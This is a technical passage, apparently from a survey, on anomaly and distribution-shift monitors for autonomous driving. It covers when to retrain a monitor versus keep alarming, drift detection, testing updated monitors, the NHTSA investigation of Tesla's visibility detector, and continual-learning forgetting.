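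A network can segment a scene badly even when its score for unknown objects is low. With the DeepLabv3+ network, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 69.1% in fog but only 35.4% at night. A monitor based on the unknown-object score could correctly report no unfamiliar objects at night while the network mislabeled much of the street.

The training also ignores the 20% of pixels in generated images that the network fits worst, because the generator sometimes draws the wrong thing. Those pixels are likely to include rare normal objects, so the filter may discard some of the examples most useful for training a monitor.

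### Learning to ignore lighting and background

A builder who has only normal images can instead train a monitor to describe a scene the same way when the lighting or background changes. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) tested this on factory products, everyday objects and handwritten digits, but not on driving data.

GNL builds on RD4AD, in which one network learns to reproduce the features that a pretrained network computes from normal images, and a poor match gives a high anomaly score. GNL also makes two altered copies of each training image and penalises differences between the copies' features and the original's. To score a new image, it picks a normal training image at random, ranks both images' feature values by size, and moves each of the new image's values part of the way towards the training image's value of the same rank.

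These are the AUROC figures:

| Test images | RD4AD | GNL |
|---|---|---|
| Factory products, original | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Factory products, changed contrast | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| Factory products, added noise | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Digits, original | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| Photographs of objects | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Cartoons of the same objects | 60.3% | 68.0% |

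GNL helped with most changes, but its AUROC still fell by about 20 points or more when the background or drawing style was new. Cao and colleagues calculated each AUROC within a single condition, so these figures, like the earlier ones for rare factory products, can't show whether a fixed threshold would flag more normal images.

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, give a causal account of what such methods need. They divide an input into content, which determines whether it is an anomaly, and style, and they assume that the environment influences only the style. The monitor's description $Z$ of a normal input should then have the same distribution in every environment. During training they add the penalty

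$$\Omega = \sum_{e \ne e'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p(Z \mid \text{normal}, e),\; p(Z \mid \text{normal}, e')\big)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are environments, such as two hospitals, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two sets of samples are.

A penalty that is too strong removes useful information. In one of their examples, an input has three numbers and is normal when the first two are equal. The third number records the environment. A description that keeps all three numbers changes in a new environment. One that keeps only the first number doesn't, but it is the same for the normal input (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1). The right description keeps the first two numbers, which show whether the input is normal, and drops the environment.

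In one of their experiments, all the training images showed waterbirds, 3,498 against land and only 184 against water, so water backgrounds were normal but rare. The researchers tested six detectors on birds against water, with land birds as the anomalies. The penalty raised AUROC by 5% to 15%, and the detectors nearly regained the accuracy they had on the common background. However, the method needs a label for the environment of each training image, so someone must already know which rare condition to account for.

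Both approaches rely on people to decide which changes are harmless. Cao and colleagues left out sideways shifts and slanting distortions because these might turn a normal image into an anomaly. In steering images, a sideways shift looks like a car drifting out of its lane, which the monitor should detect. Darkening an image doesn't make a factory product defective, but it may stop a steering network from detecting the road. Carvalho and colleagues' assumption also fails in heavy rain, which changes content as well as style by hiding lane markings the car needs.

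### One score from a vision foundation model

By contrast, the monitors that Keser and colleagues tested are meant to flag every kind of change. They use features from four families of large pretrained models. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, DINO and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in words.

They combined these with five ways of modelling normal features: average similarity to the training images, similarity to their mean, a boundary around most of them (a one-class support vector machine), a mixture of bell curves, and a normalising flow. A normalising flow is a reversible network that transforms the features so that they follow a bell curve, which makes their density easy to calculate.

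With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the figures that varied were the missed shifts, which the paper labels "FPR95". With normalising flows, one version of each model missed the following shares of changed images:

| Change | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected obstacles | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
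| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

No combination was best for everything. For real rain, the same version of CLIP with a one-class support vector machine missed only 14% of images. The models caught nearly all images that combined new objects with new surroundings, such as Indian streets. Features from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes did much worse, missing at least 81% of images with artificial rain.

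The score doesn't show which kind of change occurred, since an obstacle and a snowfall both lower the estimated density. Comparing two scores might help. GradNorm, which uses a segmentation network's gradients, missed only 6% of images with dense artificial fog but 94% of those with artificial objects, while Grounding DINO with a flow missed almost none of either. If only the second monitor raised an alarm, an object would be the more likely cause. This is less reliable on real photographs, where GradNorm missed only 43% of the images with obstacles, perhaps because the streets themselves were different.

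The single score carries some information about risk. Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network on images of Indian streets. When they kept only the quarter of images closest to the training data, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Even these familiar-looking images remained hard for the network.

### Does weather live in the fine detail?

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, propose separating the two kinds of change by scale. They blur an image $x$ to get its coarse structure $x_L$, and subtract this from the original to get the fine detail $x_H$. They then define the shifts as follows:

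- In a semantic shift, the distribution of $x_L$ changes, while the fine detail that goes with a given coarse structure stays about the same.
- In a covariate shift, the distribution of $x_L$ stays about the same, while $p(x_H \mid x_L)$ changes.

The detector CovariateFlow uses a normalising flow to estimate how probable an image's fine detail is given its coarse structure. This suits it to detecting camera faults, such as sensor noise or a slight loss of focus, which alter texture but not layout.

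Fog doesn't fit the definition, because it drastically changes the coarse structure of an image. Suppose 30% of the light from a distant scene gets through fog with a brightness of 200. A dark car with a brightness of 50 then appears at 155, and a wall behind it with a brightness of 150 appears at 185, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 30. A car dozens of pixels wide belongs almost entirely to the coarse structure, because the blur that Viviers and colleagues use has a standard deviation of one pixel and preserves 82% of the contrast even in a pattern that repeats every ten pixels.

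The detector might miss fog because fog weakens coarse edges and fine texture together, and faint texture beside faint edges is normal for a plain wall or an overcast sky. Thin streaks of rain affect the fine detail, but drops on the lens and reflections on the road can be many pixels wide. A very small object, such as a distant animal only two pixels across, would count mainly as fine detail because the blur removes more than half of its contrast.

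### A low sun that the training data seldom show

If only a few training drives include sunny evenings with glare and long shadows, Keser and colleagues' monitors are the most likely to wrongly flag such an evening as a shift, because rare scenes have a low density. CovariateFlow also uses a density, so unusual glare could raise its score. It is partly protected against rare road layouts because it scores only how well the detail fits the layout, but it has had few examples from which to learn what detail fits a rare one.

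ATTA could make the same mistake in its first step, where it compares the image with averages over all the training data. It would then adjust the network unnecessarily but would not raise an alarm. However, a builder who used the probability $P$ to detect weather would wrongly record a change in conditions.

The network trained on generated images has been shown clear days in 100 cities, but the image prompts don't mention the height of the sun. Its more likely error is to mistake a long shadow for an unknown object. GNL would work if the glare resembled one of the alterations used in training, and Carvalho and colleagues' penalty would help if somebody had labelled low sun as an environment. Without that preparation, the builder needs evidence gathered over time, because one frame can't show whether the glare will disappear after the next bend.

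## Deciding whether to adapt to new conditions or raise an alarm

When conditions have changed permanently, the builder can retrain the monitor to accept them or let it keep raising alarms. The type of weather doesn't determine the choice. Stocco and Tonella treated rain as a condition for the monitor to learn in one experiment and as a hazard for it to detect in the next.

### Light rain and heavy rain

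In 2020, Stocco and Tonella drove a simulated car around the Lake track in light rain of 100 to 1,000 particles a second. The monitor had been trained only on sunny driving. Its false-alarm rate was 5.1% in sunshine, close to the 5% it was set to allow, but 13.5% in the rain, or 143 likely false alarms. Retraining on the wrongly flagged frames cut these to 13, a rate of about 1% at the same threshold. The car failed twice in the rain, and the monitor detected both failures before retraining and still did afterwards.

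The 2021 study used the same simulator and type of monitor as the 2020 experiment, but its steering network could not cope with rain that rose to 10,000 particles a second, so the monitor had to predict that rain as a hazard. Whether a monitor should learn new conditions or warn about them therefore depends on whether the main system can cope with them. A better steering network would raise the amount of rain at which the monitor should warn, and a higher speed would probably lower it. The car in the 2020 experiment drove at only 15 miles an hour, half the speed of its training laps, so the same drizzle might not be safe at 30.

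The light rain was not clearly safe even at 15 miles an hour, because the car failed twice in it and never in sunshine. If both failures happened near 1,000 particles a second, a cautious builder might train the monitor to accept rain only up to 500. The 2020 experiment stopped at 1,000 particles a second, so it can't show whether the retrained monitor would still warn of a downpour in time.

### Three questions before adapting

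A builder can decide what to do by asking three questions:

1. Has the stream of inputs changed, according to a shift test like those described earlier?
2. Does the main system still perform well?
3. Are the conditions within the domain for which the main system has approval?

The monitor should learn to accept an input only if the input belongs to the approved domain and the main system handles it well. If the stream has not changed, the builder can give more weight to rare frames. After a lasting change, the builder needs new training data and a new threshold.

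| Case | Stream changed? | Main system performs well? | Within approved domain? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sunny bend | No | Yes | Yes | Retrain the monitor with more weight on the bend |
| Light rain | Yes | Yes, if repeated drives confirm it | Depends on the approved rain limit | Retrain the monitor if the limit allows it |
| Heavy rain | Yes | No | Usually not | Keep the alarm and retrain the main system |
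| Camera fault | Yes | Perhaps at first | No | Keep the alarm and repair the camera |

The car was designed to drive in sunshine and has taken the bend safely many times, so there is no reason not to train the monitor on this case.

If a car is approved only for dry roads, driving well in drizzle is a reason to seek wider approval, but the monitor should keep raising alarms until that approval is granted.

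Stocco and Tonella say that when the main system repeatedly breaks its safety limits, monitoring is no longer enough and the operator must shut the system down for retraining and testing. A car that repeatedly leaves the road in heavy rain must therefore be shut down even if it was approved for heavy rain, because the failures show that the approval was a mistake.

Retraining the main system takes longer than retraining the monitor. An autoencoder monitor needs only images, but a steering network also needs the right steering angle for each image, which a person can hardly judge from a single frame. Stocco and Tonella suggest getting the angles by having a person drive through a simulation of the new conditions, or by looking for similar images in the existing training data. The builder should retrain and test the main system first, because otherwise the monitor could learn to accept heavy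 rain long before the car can drive in it.

If a car's camera starts to blur, the car may drive well at first, but it was approved on the assumption that the camera works, and the fault may get worse.

A gradual fault can also go undetected by a monitor that retrains regularly. Suppose worsening blur raises the average reconstruction error by 2% a week. With a threshold at 1.46 times the original average, as in Stocco and Calzana's example, the average frame would trigger an alarm after 20 weeks. If the monitor retrained every week and fully learned the latest blur, the increase would never exceed 2% and the blur would not trigger an alarm. Keeping an unchanged copy of the original monitor for comparison would reveal the fault.

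The monitor has to warn within seconds, but deciding whether to adapt can take days. The alarm should stay on until the builder has answered all three questions.

### What an approved domain requires

Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers define the approved domain, or operational design domain, at the start of development, from descriptions of the system and its environment. It includes limits on conditions such as rain and wind speed. A rain limit of "up to 1,000 particles a second" would be usable in the simulator, but the monitor's builder would have to guess what "light rain" covers.

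The domain forms part of the safety case, the documented evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If the system learns from data, the engineers have to show that the training data cover the domain, exclude inputs from outside it, record conditions accurately and contain a suitable balance of different kinds of input. Independent testers then check the trained model. Hodge and colleagues also want measurable requirements for the monitor, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.

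A few weeks of good driving can't replace this process. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ from what its designers expected. Such a car might do well until it reached a kind of junction nobody had tested.

The safety case has to remain valid while the system is in use. Hodge and colleagues describe several responses to a monitor's alarm, including asking a human for help and switching to a fallback mode with reduced performance. Lasting changes, such as a new road layout, can also lead engineers to retrain both the main model and the monitor, and to revise the safety case.

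A monitor that retrains itself every week is difficult to fit into a safety approval process, because each new version differs from the approved one. The safety case could cover the updating procedure, with limits on what the monitor may learn and tests that every version must pass.

### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla shows the danger of a car failing to recognise conditions it can't handle. The company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

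The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) escalated its investigation of this detector in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the detector either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla found that a later version of the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was also looking into six more recent incidents.

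The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when the regulator sent Tesla a list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly recognising objects or the road ahead. It notes that wipers and headlights may be enough for ordinary rain and darkness. As in the two rain experiments, the dividing line depends on what the system can handle.

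The letter asks Tesla which conditions the system recognises and keeps driving in, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it can't recognise. It also asks how the system identifies poor visibility, for example from confidence scores or the status of its sensors, and how long each step from recognition to warning takes.

The nine crashes exclude drives on which the detector gave a timely warning, so they do not measure its overall accuracy. The true number may also be higher, because Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

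### When to retrain

Stocco and Tonella want a monitor to ignore brief changes and adapt to lasting ones as soon as possible. They suggest retraining when a buffer of collected frames is full, after a set time, or under some combination of these conditions. A small buffer allows quick adaptation, but each retraining takes considerable time and computing power.

In the light-rain experiment, the monitor falsely flagged 13.5% of frames in light rain. At that rate and 13 frames a second, a buffer of 100 frames would fill in 57 seconds. In sunshine, at the false-alarm rate before any retraining, it would take two and a half minutes. A passing shower could therefore trigger retraining, so the size of the buffer can't be used to tell a brief change from a lasting one. Requiring frames from several days before retraining would be safer.

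The builder also has to decide which older data to keep. Stocco and Tonella recommend keeping an archive of earlier samples so that the monitor doesn't adapt only to the latest conditions. They also suggest limiting it to representative examples, because retraining takes longer as the archive grows. The builder would have to make sure that rare scenes stay in the archive, or the sunny bend could drop out and cause false alarms again.

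### A fixed schedule or a detected change

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compared retraining anomaly detectors on a fixed schedule with retraining them only after a drift detector found a change, using 67 records of internet traffic and 17 of server activity. The drift detector compared features of recent data, such as their variance, with those of earlier data. Both the drift checks and the scheduled retraining took place weekly for the traffic records and daily for the server records.

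These are the F1 scores for an autoencoder designed for sequences:

| When retrained | Data used | Internet traffic | Server activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Original data | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| On a schedule | All data so far | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| After detected drift | All data so far | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| On a schedule | Newest data only | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| After detected drift | Newest data only | 0.41 | 0.36 |

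Retraining on a schedule did at least as well as waiting for detected drift in every comparison. When models were retrained on only the newest data, the two approaches had nearly the same precision, but waiting lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.55 on internet traffic and from 0.48 to 0.46 on server activity. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the drift detector missed some changes. They did not measure how much computing time waiting saved, but the saving would have been limited in the first period, when the detector reported drift in more than half of the records.

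These results only weakly support retraining a car's monitor on a schedule. The autoencoder's training data excluded labelled anomalies, but a car's recordings have no such labels. Unless someone screened the frames, scheduled retraining would add heavy rain to the training data along with everything else. After a wet month, using only the newest data would also make the monitor stop recognising sunshine as normal. Even on the internet traffic, discarding old data didn't help every detector. The F1 score of one that analyses signal frequencies fell from 0.25 to 0.19.

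### Combining gradual learning with drift detection

Li, Malialis and Polycarpou (2023), in *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection in Streaming Data*, combined gradual updates with a drift detector that can replace the whole autoencoder. The method works as follows:

1. Keep a window of recent inputs, and update the autoencoder and its threshold whenever a set share of the window is new.
2. Compare the reconstruction errors of the latest 200 inputs with those of 200 earlier ones, using a test based on their ranks (the Mann–Whitney U test).
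3. If the p-value falls below 0.01, raise a warning, pause the updates and start collecting inputs separately.
4. If the p-value falls below 0.001, train a new autoencoder on the collected inputs and discard the old one.
5. If this doesn't happen within a set time, cancel the warning and delete the collected inputs.

The time limit is meant to keep the method from replacing the autoencoder after a brief change. However, the rank test, like the betting tests, can flag a run of similar video frames as a lasting change. Suppose 47 of the latest 200 frames come from a rare bend and all have higher errors than the 200 earlier frames, while the other 153 are ordinary. The p-value would be about 0.00005, and the method would replace the autoencoder because of three and a half seconds of safe driving. If the bend lasted only 13 frames, the p-value would be about 0.26 and the method would not react.

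Li and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and two sets of handwritten digits, with anomalies making up 1% or 0.1% of the inputs. It recovered better than gradual updates alone on three of the four. The exception was one of the digit sets, where the change was a 10% shift in the images' width and height. Because the old and new images were similar, the existing autoencoder could build on what it had learned, while a new one had to learn from scratch. Light rain may be similar, since most of the road looks the same as before.

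In both artificial datasets, normal and anomalous inputs swapped places, and the method counted as successful if it then accepted what it had previously flagged. A car's monitor that did this in heavy rain would train a new autoencoder on rainy frames and stop warning while the car still couldn't drive safely. The drift test shows only that the stream has changed, so the builder would need to add checks on the main system's performance and the approved domain before step 4.

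In their main comparison, Li and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of recent errors, so about a fifth of recent inputs exceeded it. A car would need a much higher threshold.

### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

EvoEye, the system that Cheng and colleagues built, finds its monitor's mistakes in simulations of Baidu's Apollo driving system, so it doesn't have to wait for new conditions on the road. Each simulation $x$ gets a score equal to the monitor's average error over its $n$ moments:

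$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_i - y_i\right|$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted risk of a collision, and $y_i$ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise.

To choose the next simulation, EvoEye picks an earlier one at random and finds others with similar settings. It then adds the mean and standard deviation of their scaled errors. The higher this sum is relative to the highest sum for any earlier simulation, the more likely EvoEye is to try similar settings next instead of searching across all possible settings. For example, if three similar simulations have scaled errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29. If the highest sum is 1, the chance of trying similar settings would be about 79%. After every 20 new simulations, EvoEye retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

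Cheng and colleagues gave EvoEye six hours of extra simulation and compared it with two other ways of using the same time. The table shows the share of dangerous frames that the monitor caught, with thresholds chosen for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%:

| Extra training data | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 25.0% | 64.8% | 25.2% |
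| Random simulations | 42.6% | 14.9% | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| Search for collisions | 39.9% | 20.4% | 65.8% | 35.9% |
| EvoEye's search | 56.4% | 32.3% | 75.0% | 48.4% |

On the highway, adding data from either random simulations or the search for collisions made the monitor catch fewer dangerous frames. Adding data from EvoEye's search improved every figure. The updated monitor caught 31% of the dangerous highway frames that the original had missed at the 5% setting, and 48% of those at the intersection.

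The same kind of updating barely affected the autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle. Its F1 score fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the intersection. The autoencoder learns only from collision-free frames, so it cannot learn directly from a collision it missed. Stocco and Tonella suggest that a triplet loss might help, because it trains a network to place normal inputs close together and known failures far from them.

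A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame can also raise false alarms on most drives. Before the extra training, Apollo's monitor gave at least one warning in all 25 highway test runs that ended in a collision, but also in about 42 of the 50 that didn't. When a warning required three consecutive flagged frames, about 39 of those 50 runs still had one.

EvoEye can update itself safely in part because the simulator records every collision and the builder chooses the range of settings in advance. Those settings controlled the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of other vehicles, but not the weather. The experiment shows that a monitor can learn traffic situations it hadn't covered, but it didn't test whether the monitor can adapt to rain.

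### Asking an operator before retraining

Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, leave the decision to retrain to a person. They recorded processor and memory use every second in seven computer services behind an automated parking system for four small ground vehicles. For each service, a trained agent chooses the most suitable of seven anomaly detectors. This gave an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.11 for the best single detector used throughout.

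Three tests check for lasting changes in the average, the shape of each measurement's distribution, and how the measurements vary together. The system notifies the operator only when all three detect a change, which reduces false notifications but causes a delay. After a real software update, the system took ten minutes to notify the operator. Even before the update, one test was at 0.1475, close to its limit of 0.15, so requiring all three to agree may have prevented a false notification.

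The software update lowered the F1 score to 0.52. The operator can then start retraining, which draws 60% of its examples from the new conditions and 40% from the old ones. Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on new data, and the score on old data was 0.69, so the agent adapted without forgetting. However, the test covered only one update, and Weiß and colleagues simulated the operator's feedback with correct labels. A real operator would make mistakes and might not review every alarm.

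During retraining, the system developed by Weiß and colleagues counts every alarm as false unless the operator confirms it. They chose this rule to avoid overwhelming operators with alarms. In a car, unreviewed alarms in heavy rain would train the monitor to treat heavy rain as normal. Leaving unreviewed frames out of the retraining data would be safer, but the monitor would adapt more slowly.

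## Testing the monitor after an update

Retraining can silence true alarms along with false ones, because whatever lowers the errors on a rare sunny bend may also lower them on fog or heavy rain. Stocco and Tonella list the retesting of an updated monitor among the challenges that their framework leaves open. A builder can run four checks before the new monitor replaces the old one:

1. Count false alarms separately for each kind of normal input, including the rare kinds.
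2. Compare the errors before and after the update on inputs that the old monitor reconstructed well.
3. Score recordings of known hazards and count how many the new monitor catches.
4. Calculate a fresh threshold and repeat the counts of false alarms and hazards with it.

The old and updated monitors should score the same recordings, none of which were used in retraining. Any difference in scores then comes from the update rather than from a different drive.

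### False alarms in each group

In the 2021 study, weighted retraining cut false alarms to an average of 11 per track. This setup used 16 latent dimensions, the variational loss, and dropout as the evidence. But Jungle produced 30 of the 33 remaining false alarms (91%), compared with 1 on Lake and 2 on Mountain.

Smaller groups, such as bridges or long shadows, need enough test cases of their own. Suppose the new monitor raises no false alarm in $n$ independent cases from a group. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be $0.95^n$:

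$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

The builder needs 59 cases without a false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. If one false alarm occurs, that number rises to 93. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a false alarm.

Frames from one bend are not independent cases. If each pass through a bend gives $m$ frames whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth about

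$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two passes through a 47-frame bend give 94 frames, but with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth only 2.2. The builder needs roughly 59 passes, with different light, speeds and positions in the lane, because identical laps in a simulator would produce nearly identical images. Even then, the result applies only to that bend. A claim about rare bends in general would need 59 different ones.

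By the same arithmetic, a monitor that catches all of 25 independent hazards could still have a true miss rate of up to 11%. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated updates to driving planners, reports its results with 95% confidence intervals, which would also be useful in tests of monitors.

### Forgetting on frames that used to be fine

In an autoencoder, catastrophic forgetting means that errors rise on inputs the network used to reconstruct well. Stocco and Tonella measured it on the frames that were below the old threshold $\gamma$. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are a frame's errors before and after retraining, their measure is the mean absolute change:

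$$F = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L}\left|e_{\text{new}}(x) - e_{\text{old}}(x)\right|, \qquad L = \{x : e_{\text{old}}(x) < \gamma\}$$

With 16 latent dimensions, the variational loss and dropout evidence, the measure averaged 38 for rebalancing and 32 for weighting over the three tracks. The gap was wider with 2 latent dimensions and squared error, where the averages were 62 for rebalancing and 39 for weighting. With 16 dimensions and squared error, the measure for weighting was about 13% of the alarm threshold on each track.

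Stocco and Tonella conclude that weighting causes less forgetting. However, the measure ignores the direction of the change, so it counts improvements as forgetting. Suppose the alarm threshold is an error of 300. A retrained monitor gets a forgetting score of 40 whether it lowers or raises every error by 40. Lowering the errors causes no new false alarms, but raising them triggers an alarm on every frame whose error used to be between 260 and 300.

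This ambiguity affects the published results. Weighting produced a smaller change than rebalancing on average for every autoencoder, but on Lake with 8 latent dimensions, squared error and dropout evidence, its change was 57, compared with 42 for rebalancing. Weighting also left 1 false alarm there, while rebalancing left 12. The larger change may consist mostly of improvements, but the measure can't show whether it does.

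Counting only the increases would fix the problem:

$$F_{+} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L}\max\left(0,\; e_{\text{new}}(x) - e_{\text{old}}(x)\right)$$

The builder should also count the frames in $L$ that now exceed the threshold, because a large increase from a very low error may be harmless. Stocco and Tonella plot an example from Lake with 2 latent dimensions and the variational loss. Rebalancing removed many of the old false alarms but created new ones, many between frames 1,100 and 1,300, a stretch of about 15 seconds. The total number of false alarms still fell, so a builder who checked only the total would have missed the new ones.

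### Heavy rain before and after retraining

To test whether the retrained monitors could still predict failures, Stocco and Tonella drove the car in heavy rain and checked for an alarm three seconds before each failure. False alarms came from separate drives in sunshine. These are the results with 16 latent dimensions, the variational loss and dropout evidence, all at the threshold from before retraining:

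| Track | Recall before | Recall, rebalanced | Recall, weighted | F1 before | F1, rebalanced | F1, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% | 79% | 82% |
| Jungle | 59% | 80% | 84% | 65% | 89% | 91% |
| Mountain | 61% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| Average | 73% | 90% | 91% | 69% | 87% | 89% |

Results were similar for warnings one to three seconds ahead and became worse beyond four seconds.

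The rise in recall is surprising because retraining used only sunny frames and lowered their errors. If it had also lowered the errors in rain, the monitor would have caught fewer failures at a fixed threshold, so the errors before failures must mostly have gone up. Perhaps the extra training made the autoencoder more specialised in sunny images and therefore worse at reconstructing rainy ones. Without a control group, it is unclear whether the weighting caused the improvement.

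Some of the smaller autoencoders did worse after retraining. On Jungle with 2 latent dimensions and squared error, recall fell from 36% to 32% with weighting and dropout evidence, and to 28% with weighting and cross-track error. In the second case, F1 rose from 43% to 44% because precision rose from 56% to 100%. A builder who looked only at F1 would have approved a monitor that missed more failures. The largest drop in recall, from 61% to 42%, was on Mountain with the same autoencoder after rebalancing with dropout evidence.

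The study allows 96 such comparisons, from eight autoencoders, three tracks, two retraining methods and two kinds of evidence. Recall fell in 7 of them, all involving autoencoders with 2 or 4 latent dimensions.

The drops on Jungle may be smaller than they look. Every recall figure there after retraining is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 test windows. The figures before retraining include 27%, 59% and 77%, which fit 22 windows but not 25. If those counts are right, the monitor that fell from 36% to 32% caught 8 of 22 windows before retraining and 8 of 25 after. The 95% confidence interval for recall with 8 of 25 caught is about 15% to 54%, and would be wider if several windows came from the same drive.

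Stocco and Tonella's claim that retraining preserves detection is well supported for rain with 8 and 16 latent dimensions. It is weaker for 2 dimensions, where the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the windows on Jungle even before retraining, so there was little detection to preserve. They tested only rain, so the results don't show whether the retrained monitors would still detect fog, snow or a failing camera.

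A builder can learn more from a small set of hazards by scoring the same recordings with the old and updated monitors and listing those where the results differ. If the update made no real difference, a lost detection would be as likely as a gained one. Six losses and no gains would then have a probability of 1 in 64, which is a good reason to reject the update. The set should include hazards that the old monitor missed, because retraining on data collected without regard to a monitor's current weaknesses may not fix them, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

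### Old and new thresholds

The choice of threshold matters because a change in it can cancel the effect of retraining or produce the same effect without any retraining.

Suppose the threshold is 300, the 95th percentile of the errors in sunshine. A rare bend that the car takes safely has an error of 330, and fog that makes it crash has an error of 360. One update lowers every error by 20%. Another lowers the error on the bend but not in the fog, and the 95th percentile in sunshine falls slightly because frames from the bend no longer have some of the highest errors.

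| | Before | Every error 20% lower | Only the bend improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the bend | 330 | 264 | 200 |
| Error in fog | 360 | 288 | 360 |
| New threshold | 300 | 240 | 290 |
| Alarms at the old threshold of 300 | Bend and fog | None | Fog |
| Alarms at the new threshold | Bend and fog | Bend and fog | Fog |

At the old threshold, the uniform update appears to have fixed the false alarm on the bend, but it has also removed the warning about fog. At the new threshold, both alarms return, just as they were before the update. Raising the original monitor's threshold from 300 to 375 would also have removed both alarms. Only the selective update stops the false alarm on the bend while keeping the fog warning, and it does so at either threshold.

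A builder should report results at both the old threshold, to show how the errors have changed, and the new one, to show what the operator will experience. It also helps to set thresholds that give the old and updated monitors the same false-alarm rate on the same sunny recordings, then compare how many hazards each catches.

After the 2021 monitors were retrained, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.95 with weighting, 16 latent dimensions, the variational loss and dropout evidence. AUROC normally summarizes performance across all thresholds, but the published values were probably calculated from yes-or-no alarms at a single threshold. When precision is 100%, that calculation gives an AUROC about halfway between the recall and 1, and the study's table matches this wherever it gives that precision: a recall of 84% goes with 0.92, 72% with 0.86 and 28% with 0.64. How well the retrained monitors would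 do at a new threshold is therefore unknown.

The new threshold should come from normal recordings that the monitor has not trained on. Errors on training frames tend to be lower, so a threshold based on them would be too low and cause extra false alarms. Some methods update the threshold continuously instead. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold can stop matching the data as a model and its reconstruction errors change. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) favours a threshold one standard deviation above the mean error, after finding that a more conservative rule could miss subtle anomalies. Large errors from anomalies raise the mean and the standard deviation, and therefore the threshold. This improved detection in that paper's tests, but in a car, a week of heavy rain could raise the threshold until the monitor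 stopped warning about the rain.

### Replaying old data

The usual defence against forgetting is replay, storing some earlier examples and mixing them into the data for each update. Faber, Corizzo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection* that forgetting can be useful when only the latest conditions matter, but is harmful when earlier conditions return, such as sunshine after a wet month.

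Continual learning benchmarks present a detector with a series of conditions. Their standard measure of forgetting is the detector's best previous score on an earlier condition minus its final score on that condition, averaged over the earlier conditions. Unlike Stocco and Tonella's measure, it is based on detection performance and counts improvement as negative forgetting.

Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026), in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, built such series from records of network traffic. These are the results for a variational autoencoder, with AUROC and forgetting both in percentage points:

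| Training data | AUROC, 6 conditions | Forgetting | AUROC, 13 conditions | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest condition only | 59.3 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 46.7 |
| Newest condition plus replay | 85.2 | 7.4 | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| All data so far | 74.5 | 6.4 | 75.9 | 9.1 |
| A separate model for each condition | 97.0 | 0 | 95.6 | 0 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting and did better than training on all the data. The paper attributes the weak results from using all the data to the very unequal sizes of the conditions, the same imbalance that causes false alarms on rare inputs. In two of the other series, however, training on all the data did slightly better than replay. Separate models did best for this autoencoder, but the test supplied the condition of each input, which a system in a car would have to detect.

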